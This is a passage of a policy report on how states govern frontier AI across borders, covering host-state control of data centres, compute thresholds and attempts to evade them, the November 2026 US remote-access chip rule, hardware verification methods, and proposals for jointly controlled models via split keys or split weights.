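Enforcement in Europe is also likely to be much slower. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to give a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission took about two years from opening a case against the social network X to imposing the first fine, in December 2025. A fine on an AI developer within the first four months of the new powers would have been remarkably quick, so the lack of one by December 2026 is little evidence of how strict the Commission will eventually be.

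### Host states in the Gulf

A host state can act directly on a data centre because its police can go there, so it doesn't need a legal claim based on exports or markets. It can cut the power, seize the machines, or order the owner and local staff to give it access. The companies can ask a local court to intervene, but the state will usually control the building while the case is heard.

At Stargate UAE, the likely owner, G42, is Emirati and the planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are American, so each government has direct power over different companies. If the two governments disagreed, the UAE could close the campus on its own but would struggle to run it as before without the American companies' staff and software.

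The published security terms come mainly from the American side. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department made its approval of chips for G42 conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. A November 2026 chip-export rule requires licences for the most advanced chips going to the UAE, except for certain pre-approved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Even after chips are installed abroad, they may need a new US authorisation if a data centre starts using them to provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

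Sending chips to the Gulf and keeping a frontier model's weights there are separate legal questions. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed that control. The US therefore no longer has a general licence requirement specifically for weights. But the letter to Anthropic shows that the government can try to impose such a requirement on a particular model overnight. In June 2026, sending a copy of Fable 5 to Abu Dhabi would have required a licence.

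American models have probably been running in the UAE for some time. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in November 2025 that the company was using its licensed chips there to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Since providers normally serve from complete copies of a model, this suggests that the UAE already hosted the weights of some American models, though not necessarily the newest ones.

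What a government would gain by seizing such a site depends on how the developer protects the weights. If they are encrypted on disk and the key is in California, the seized disks are of little use. But the chips can compute only with decrypted weights, so a running site is more exposed than one that has lost power, unless the hardware also protects its memory. A Gulf state that took an American model by force could also expect to get no more American chips, and its stolen copy would soon be out of date.

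No host government is publicly known to have seized a data centre to obtain a frontier model, forced a company to hand over a model's weights, or cut a site's power to stop a model. A seizure or a long power cut would be hard to hide. An order to provide access could easily remain secret, so the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that no such order has been issued.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres are the only large physical intervention so far, and Iran was neither home, host nor market for the models concerned. A host state can usually expect to decide who enters a data centre on its territory, but it cannot guarantee this when it is at war.

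### When two states give opposite orders

Suppose a French bank uses a model from a Californian developer, and an American cloud company stores the prompts and replies in Frankfurt. A US court investigating a cyberattack orders the cloud company to hand over six months of logs.

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data under their control even when it is stored abroad. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, a foreign court order for personal data is not enforceable in the EU by itself and needs a basis such as a treaty between the countries. A company that sends the data without such a basis needs another legal ground for doing so, or it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. If it refuses to send the data, the US court can hold it in contempt.

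The company can ask the US court to narrow the order or to send the request through the treaty channel, which is slower but lets European authorities check it first. It could also have avoided part of the conflict by encrypting the logs with a key that only the bank holds, because it could not then hand over readable text. The American investigators would have to ask the bank instead. This protects the bank's customers but works poorly if the bank's own employees carried out the attack.

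Conflicts over a shutdown depend more on physical control. Take a developer in California with replicas in Texas and Abu Dhabi. The United States orders it to stop serving foreigners, and the UAE, whose hospitals rely on the model, orders the Abu Dhabi site to continue. (No such Emirati order is known. The example is invented.)

| Who runs the Abu Dhabi site | What the US can do | What the UAE can do | Likely result |
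|---|---|---|---|
| An American company, with the keys to the weights in California | Order the operator and the developer to stop | Fine the companies, detain local staff or seize the machines | The service stops |
| An Emirati company that holds a usable replica | Threaten penalties, and withhold chips and support | Order the company to continue | The service continues without the developer |

The American order works in the first case because the site cannot run without help from California. More generally, an order to continue is harder to enforce than an order to stop. A running site needs power, working chips, usable weights and somebody to operate it, and a state that controls any one of these can stop the service there. If instead the UAE demanded a shutdown and the US forbade it, the UAE could cut the power.

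In the second case, the American order could make the system less safe. The Emirati operator would keep serving the model, but the developer would no longer send it new bans or classifiers, or watch its logs for misuse. Expiring permissions would prevent this only if the operator could not remove the permission check from its copy of the software. A home state that wants its orders to work abroad therefore has an interest in who operates the foreign site and whether that operator ever holds weights it can run by itself.

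## Rules that depend on where and how much compute is used

A state's power over a developer or data centre is useful only if the state knows which ones to watch. Most AI projects are too small to worry about, so lawmakers use computing power to identify the rest. The EU counts the total computation used to train a model. A revoked American order also counted the computing capacity of each site, and a new American rule counts how much capacity certain foreign customers can use. Splitting a training run across several sites affects each of these counts differently.

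### Counting a model and counting a site

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on the Act's heavier duties.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second (FLOP/s).

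FLOP measures how much computation went into a model, while FLOP/s measures how fast a site can compute.

Suppose a developer has 150,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of NVIDIA's H100. It trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed. The training compute is

150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

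The developer can put all the chips in one place or divide them equally among three sites.

| | One site | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Capacity of each site | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 0.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Over the cluster test of 10²⁰ FLOP/s? | Yes | No |
| Training compute of the model | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP? | Yes | Yes |

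After the split, no site meets the cluster test, but the model is still 52 times over the EU threshold. It would also have exceeded the order's limit for models. Splitting a run can raise its training compute, because replicas that rarely synchronise may need more computation to reach the same quality.

The cluster test had one advantage over a count of training compute, because a site's capacity is fixed before a run starts and outsiders can estimate it from the building and its power supply. A model's training compute grows during the run, and often only the developer knows the figure. Splitting a run across three sites owned by different companies doesn't lower the total, but it makes the total harder for anyone except the developer to check, because none of the owners can work it out from its own records.

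### The argument against compute thresholds

Compute governance is the use of chips and data centres as a means of regulating AI. The argument that distribution undermines it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large training run no longer needs one large site.
2. Smaller sites are harder to notice.
3. Governments can enforce compute rules only on runs that they notice.
4. Distribution therefore lets large runs escape the rules.

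The policy analyst Dean Ball made a version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. His main example is "know your customer" rules, which require data centres to check who their large customers are. SB 1047 would have required these checks only for customers using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and Ball expected a rule then under discussion at the US Commerce Department to have a similar limit. He objected that anyone could avoid the checks by splitting a training run into parts that each stayed below the limit. He wasn't very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would do this, but thought others might.

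Ball also objected to compute thresholds for reasons unrelated to distance. Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those companies, they miss dangerous models, because developers also learn to get more out of the same computing power. As an example, he says that models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion weights, on important benchmarks only 18 months after its release. He also thought SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, because they improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a count of training compute leaves out that time.

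Ball listed several things that nobody knew in 2024, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Since then, INTELLECT-1 has been trained on machines with many owners, and one of Google's tests has mixed two generations of chips, but both models were too small to show whether frontier training could work this way.

Kryś and colleagues describe a similar risk, which they call compute structuring, after the banking term for splitting a deposit to stay under a reporting limit. In their example, someone divides a training run into smaller workloads that run in parallel with different cloud providers. They think low-communication training makes this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up with the risk.

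Under a test like the one in Order 14110, a developer that uses three smaller sites has nothing to report. Under the EU's rule, the developer must still report the model, and it breaks the law if it doesn't. Lawmakers would therefore have to change the definition to prevent structuring under a test like the Order's, whereas enforcing the EU's rule requires a way to detect unreported models.

### How much would stay visible

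Kryś and colleagues conclude that distributing a run through low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but not how much they need, and that export controls on chips therefore remain relevant. They also suggest extending these controls to the networking equipment inside each machine and to the speed of a chip's memory.

The smaller sites would also still be large. The biggest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite forecasts of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Ten sites sharing a 5-gigawatt run would need 500 megawatts each, several times as much as a whole frontier run needed in 2025. The second premise is therefore weak for frontier training.

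In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Companies that rent out chips already measure each customer's chip use and network traffic. If they shared this information with one another, a customer could not easily hide a large training run by dividing it among them.

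This reply also weakens the third premise. Governments can ask the companies that sold or rented out the chips, so they do not have to find a run by looking for buildings. But the usefulness of those companies' records depends on cooperation. A cloud company that suspects a customer of structuring may not know what the customer does elsewhere, and Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information.

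Two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would help most with companies that already want to cooperate.

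Heim and Pilz's argument about fibre has held up less well. They expected a distributed run to need large amounts of new cable, which construction work would reveal. That is true of lockstep training, but a run that synchronises infrequently may need only existing connections. According to the Transformer article, reinforcement learning could also remove some of the signs that governments rely on, though Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calls this highly uncertain.

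The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed that governments register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

The argument against compute thresholds is strong for rules that count the compute at a single site, but much weaker for rules that count a model's total compute, at least while a few companies own most of the chips and governments can inspect their records. It would become stronger if people could train a frontier model by pooling machines that no large company owns.

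### How fast decentralised runs are growing

Volunteers and startups still train models with far less compute than frontier developers. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

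Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the projects would have to find enough chips. The largest active network in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, delivered an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s, some of it idle at any time, but a volunteer project can reach only a fraction of that. Epoch AI therefore looked at the two largest networks that strangers have built together for other purposes.

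| Network | Size | Training run that a network of that size could support |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency | Equipment worth about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the same money bought a one-gigawatt AI site |

From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for the current growth to continue for another three to six years. Both comparisons are loose. Bitcoin pays its participants, and a volunteer AI project would need a similar reward to attract so much equipment. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so speeds do not carry over directly.

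Even the smaller of the two runs would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would fall under the EU's strictest rules if somebody offered it in Europe, but a project without a central coordinator might have no obvious developer to notify the Commission. Regulators could face this problem long before decentralised training reaches the frontier.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that growth in decentralised training runs has slowed. Another year at the earlier rate would have produced a decentralised run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI documented in 2026, used roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP if it trained on about a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did. That is within the range Epoch AI had already reported. If frontier runs have grown fivefold from Grok 4's level, they now use about 6,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. These estimates are this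 report's own and rest on one run and a projected frontier, and a larger decentralised run could appear at any time. They do not suggest, however, that the gap between decentralised and frontier runs closed during the year.

However, Kryś and colleagues report that the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each used decentralised training to pretrain models of around 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit what regulation can achieve, because enforcement that depends on large data centres will not reach models small enough to train without them.

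### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting chips in another country is a more immediate problem for governments than volunteer training, because it already involves leading developers. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to companies based in China. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the wording did not make clear whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and only rented out their computing power. Many companies assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips.

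*USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, an article on the Polish site Telepolis.pl, summarises press reports from autumn 2025 claiming that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their Qwen and Doubao models on NVIDIA chips in rented South-East Asian data centres. It also cites a more detailed *Wall Street Journal* report about INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that reportedly got access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found INF Tech as a customer, so they were in Indonesia because a company that could not buy them wanted to use them.

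These reports concern ordinary data centres with known owners. They do not show that Alibaba or ByteDance split a single run between countries. A Chinese company can move a whole run abroad without the new methods for training over long distances.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered model weights, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different conditions for different groups of countries. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another year and a half.

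### The American rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the export-control bureau BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower one, which took effect on 19 November. The main part of the new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent company is in one of those places.

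The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips would be more than three times the limit even if each were no faster than an H100.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. By this report's calculation, 750 H100s have less than a hundredth of the capacity in Order 14110's threshold for a cluster. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take over a year to reach the EU's training-compute threshold for a model.

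Under the rule, BIS adds up the computing power that restricted companies receive at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company uses 500 H100s at a site in Malaysia and 500 at a linked site in Norway, BIS counts 1,000. Under Order 14110, the two sites would have counted separately.

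Two sites that share a training run seem to fit this definition because they regularly exchange weights. But the definition does not mention training, and Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up sites to be a key issue in the public comments. The sites might also have different owners, and neither owner would directly know what the customer does at the other site.

BIS makes chip suppliers responsible for finding out about a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule also applies to whoever has the chips later, including a data centre operator that played no part in importing them.

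A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that chips sent to these countries have a higher risk of being diverted to prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS each month.

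The rules on renting therefore depend on the chip, the customer or the use, and sometimes on more than one. The next table shows how the new rule would apply to a hypothetical data centre in Malaysia that is about to receive 1,000 H100s.

| Owner of the site | Who will use the chips | Licence needed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Japanese company, for its own models | No, but the supplier has to report | Neither the owner nor the customer is restricted |
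| Malaysian company | Japanese company, for its own models | Yes | The chip and its destination |
| American company | Chinese company, to train a model | Yes | The customer |
| American company | Japanese company, to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes | The customer's customer |
| American company | Chinese company, only to recommend products to shoppers | No, but the supplier has to report | The use |

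The fourth row follows Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. The last row reflects an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest content and products. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, so a company could not rely on it to train a chatbot.

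The part of the rule that depends on the customer applies worldwide. If a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI looked for chips in Europe instead of South-East Asia, a European data centre would need the same licence to provide it with more than the limit. The EU's threshold would matter only if Moonshot offered a large enough model in Europe.

Enforcement will depend heavily on foreign companies and governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. The US can also act against individual companies. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Megaspeed had been accused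 of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The new rule makes a large exception to BIS's long-standing advice that renting out computing power is not an export. WilmerHale notes that the law itself has not changed, and considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for all parts of the rule.

BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already reminded exporters that dropping the Diffusion Rule did not lift the older licence requirement for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies. With the November rule, it claimed that the older requirement had always covered some renting, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invited companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.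 Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

BIS has a better case for regulating the sale of chips to a data centre than for regulating their rental. A sale sends goods abroad, which export law has always covered, and governments often attach conditions on how the buyer may use them. The Commerce Department's licensing terms for certain chip exports to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), require buyers to screen their remote users. An export is harder to identify when a foreign company that already owns the chips accepts a new customer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, although the company keeps the chips.

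The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. It would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports and transfers, including by issuing licences and imposing penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators from both parties introduced their own version. BIS had argued for the bill, which makes it harder for the bureau to claim now that it never needed one.

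The bill had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Congress may achieve a similar result another way. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the updated text of one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

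The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more freedom than the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would let BIS decide which kinds of remote access need a licence and tighten or relax the rules as it does for exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a ban that covers only China and the most advanced chips, and only Congress could lift it. BIS's authority over renting in other cases could still be challenged in court.

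## Verification and joint control between states

A government that sets conditions on chips or models abroad usually has to rely on what companies tell it. It can send inspectors, but the operator of a site can load different software once they leave. Several technical checks could let one state confirm remotely what a site in another state is doing. Some researchers also want states to share control of a model, so that none of them can run it alone.

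### Where the chips are

To check where a chip is, a state needs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance between them. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

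A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the chip may just have a poor connection. The check is also too coarse for border regions, since a chip in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru can answer about as quickly as one in Singapore. It is unreliable if someone has extracted the key, because they could answer from a cheap machine next to the server. Even a successful check doesn't show what the chip is computing.

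*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-only location checks as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. In March 2026, however, the American semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia reportedly told Congressman Bill Foster in private that it could do such tracking, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, claims that prototypes already run on H100 chips.

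At the end of November, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' identity and location for American audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is strong evidence that location checks are feasible, at least where the data centre cooperates.

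The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. It is apparently one of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, since the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it with the AI OVERWATCH Act in July. The Commerce Department could choose the method, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits, certification by an American company or signals from a landmark server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be periodic, not random, so a site's operator could remove anything incriminating before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

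The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the added software. That risk seems greater for a remote off-switch than for a program that only responds to a server.

### What the site is running

Attestation can show which software and weights a chip has loaded. If France has tested a model, for example, attestation could help it check whether a site in Abu Dhabi serves the same version with the same classifiers.

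1. France sends the site a random number, so that the site can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip checks its basic software as it starts. Each program then computes a hash of whatever it loads next, including the classifiers and the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file changes.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer built into it.
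4. France checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested.

A match shows that a genuine chip loaded the tested files, but not that the files are safe. Confidence in their safety depends on how well France tested them. The check also covers only the chips that respond to it. Another model could be running on other machines at the site, so France would still need inspectors, a register of chips or a record of the site's power consumption.

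Nvidia's H100 already has built-in keys, checks its firmware at startup and can produce signed reports. Cloud companies use such features to reassure customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial gap between these features and attestation that could resist a government with physical access to the chips.

Attestation alone doesn't prevent the site's owner from reading or changing the memory afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in an isolated part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner cannot look into. A developer can send the weights encrypted and release the key only after a successful attestation, so that the weights are readable only inside this environment.

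Confidential computing works only as long as the isolation holds. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an early version for ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. An attacker can also work out secrets from a chip's power consumption or timing, and a host state could keep measuring equipment attached for as long as it liked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, as frontier models require. Its source for this is older, and Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation, so the limit may no longer apply.

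### Which model gave an answer

An inspector can also check a site by its outputs. The site records all prompts and replies and gives the inspector a hash of the record, so that the site cannot alter the record later without being detected. The inspector picks some replies at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model the site has declared. One forward pass over a prompt and its reply gives the probability of every token in the reply, so the inspector doesn't have to generate the reply again. Rounding differences make an exact match unreliable, but a reply from a very different model would contain many tokens that the declared model considers improbable.

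If another model wrote 1% of the replies, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrote one in 10,000, the inspector would need to sample about 30,000 for the same chance. A slightly altered model is harder to catch by sampling, because someone who has weakened only its refusals may leave its ordinary answers almost unchanged. A hash of the weights would reveal the change far more reliably.

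The record also has to be complete. Customers could send the inspector copies of the replies they receive, which would expose a site that secretly swapped the model, but not one that also ran the model for its own government and kept those requests out of the record. Secrecy is also a problem because the inspector needs the weights and readable prompts. One answer is to use a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, as the researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed for checking training records.

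| Check | What success proves | Main assumptions | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip's key is within a certain distance | The key is still in the chip, and the server is honest | Prototypes, and a commercial tracking tool at some sites |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded particular software and weights | The manufacturer's keys are safe, and the tester understood the software | Commercial for cloud security, unproven against a host state |
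| Confidential computing | The owner cannot read or change what runs inside, if the isolation works | The hardware has no exploitable flaw | Commercial, with doubts about large models and physical attacks |
| Re-running outputs | The sampled replies fit the declared model | The record is complete, and the inspector has the right weights | Mostly research, with no publicly known use between states |

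None of these checks is strong enough by itself to catch a determined government. *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways of governing served models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break. This standard is sensible because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

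States might also trust equipment more if they helped to design it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic instruments for verifying limits on nuclear tests, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends as a precedent for AI. The comparison is imperfect because both countries could build their own seismometers, whereas few countries can make advanced AI chips.

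### Plans for a shared model

All these checks leave the host state with a working system that it could misuse after expelling the inspectors. Joint control is meant to prevent that. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls the idea shared model governance, meaning that training or inference can go ahead only if all parties agree.

The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It describes a project, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the computing power would be in the US. If technically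 feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This is meant to stop the US from taking over the data centres once the project had succeeded. A comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* also suggests giving encrypted chunks of the weights to the founders.

Other plans share decisions or money but not technical control:

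- Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources and share costs, access and key decisions.
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", whose members could withhold investment if they had concerns about safety.
- *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would put all advanced development in one highly secure facility, which would have to stand on somebody's territory.
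- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sending the finished weights to licensed organisations in every member country, so each country would have a full copy.

The argument that technical joint control can prevent any state from running the model alone has four premises:

1. Each state holds only a part of what it takes to run the model.
2. A part is useless alone.
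3. No state can copy or rebuild the rest.
4. The divided system is still fast enough to use.

Ordinary replication does not satisfy the first premise. If five states each hold a complete replica of a model, each can run it alone, so they do not share control over it.

### Who can run the model and who can block it

States can satisfy the first premise by encrypting the weights and dividing the key. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing in the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two states together should be able to recover it. Somebody draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each state one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one state can't tell where the right one crosses. If the rule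 should require three states, the line becomes a parabola. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point gives no clue at all.)

| Arrangement among five states | Who can run the model | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy at every site | Any one state | Only all five together |
| Key split, three of five needed | Any three | Any three |
| Key split, five of five needed | Only all five together | Any one state |

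If t of n states must agree to run a model, any t of them can run it and any n − t + 1 can block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising t makes the model harder to run and easier to block.

Forethought's two-thirds rule would let any six of the nine founders decrypt the weights and any four prevent it. Six founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the US, even though the US could veto deploying a model or releasing its weights, since those decisions would also require two-thirds of all votes and the US would have 52%. The project could fix this by giving some states more parts of the key. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) describes this option. If the US held four of twelve parts, each other founder held one, and decryption required nine, the US and at least five other founders would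 have to take part.

Once enough states have combined their parts of a split key, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. After that, no state can block decryption by withholding its part. Threshold cryptography lets each state do its share of the decryption without revealing its part of the key, and the American standards body NIST is standardising such methods, according to *Thetacrypt* (2025). But decryption still produces readable weights, so the states have to keep anyone from holding the full set in readable form, either by dividing the model itself or by decrypting it only inside trusted hardware.

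### Splitting the weights

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed that each party hold some of a model's weights. To test how safe this is, they gave an attacker part of a trained model and all its training data, and measured how much training it took to restore the model's performance. The amount depended more on which weights were missing than on how many. Models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to restore than image classifiers. Having part of a model may therefore save a rival a lot of training or very little.

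Pluralis Research, a startup, has since built the closest technical precedent. It wants many owners to train a model in a pipeline, with each machine holding only some of the layers. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives the goal as an "open, uncensored" and publicly owned rival to the big developers, which is very different from control by governments. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and another with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines. It compressed the data passing between layers up to 100-fold. The larger run used about a thousandth of a frontier model's training compute, so it shows that training with split weights works, but not that it works at frontier scale.

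A participant in such a network could still collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining until it had held every group of layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by changing the parts regularly so that old and new ones don't work together. As a simplified example, one machine multiplies its output by 5 and the next divides its input by 5, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. Later, both machines triple that number to 15. Someone who combines the old first part with the new second part then multiplies by 5 but divides by 15, and gets a wrong result. The real method uses random matrices with millions of entries instead of single numbers.

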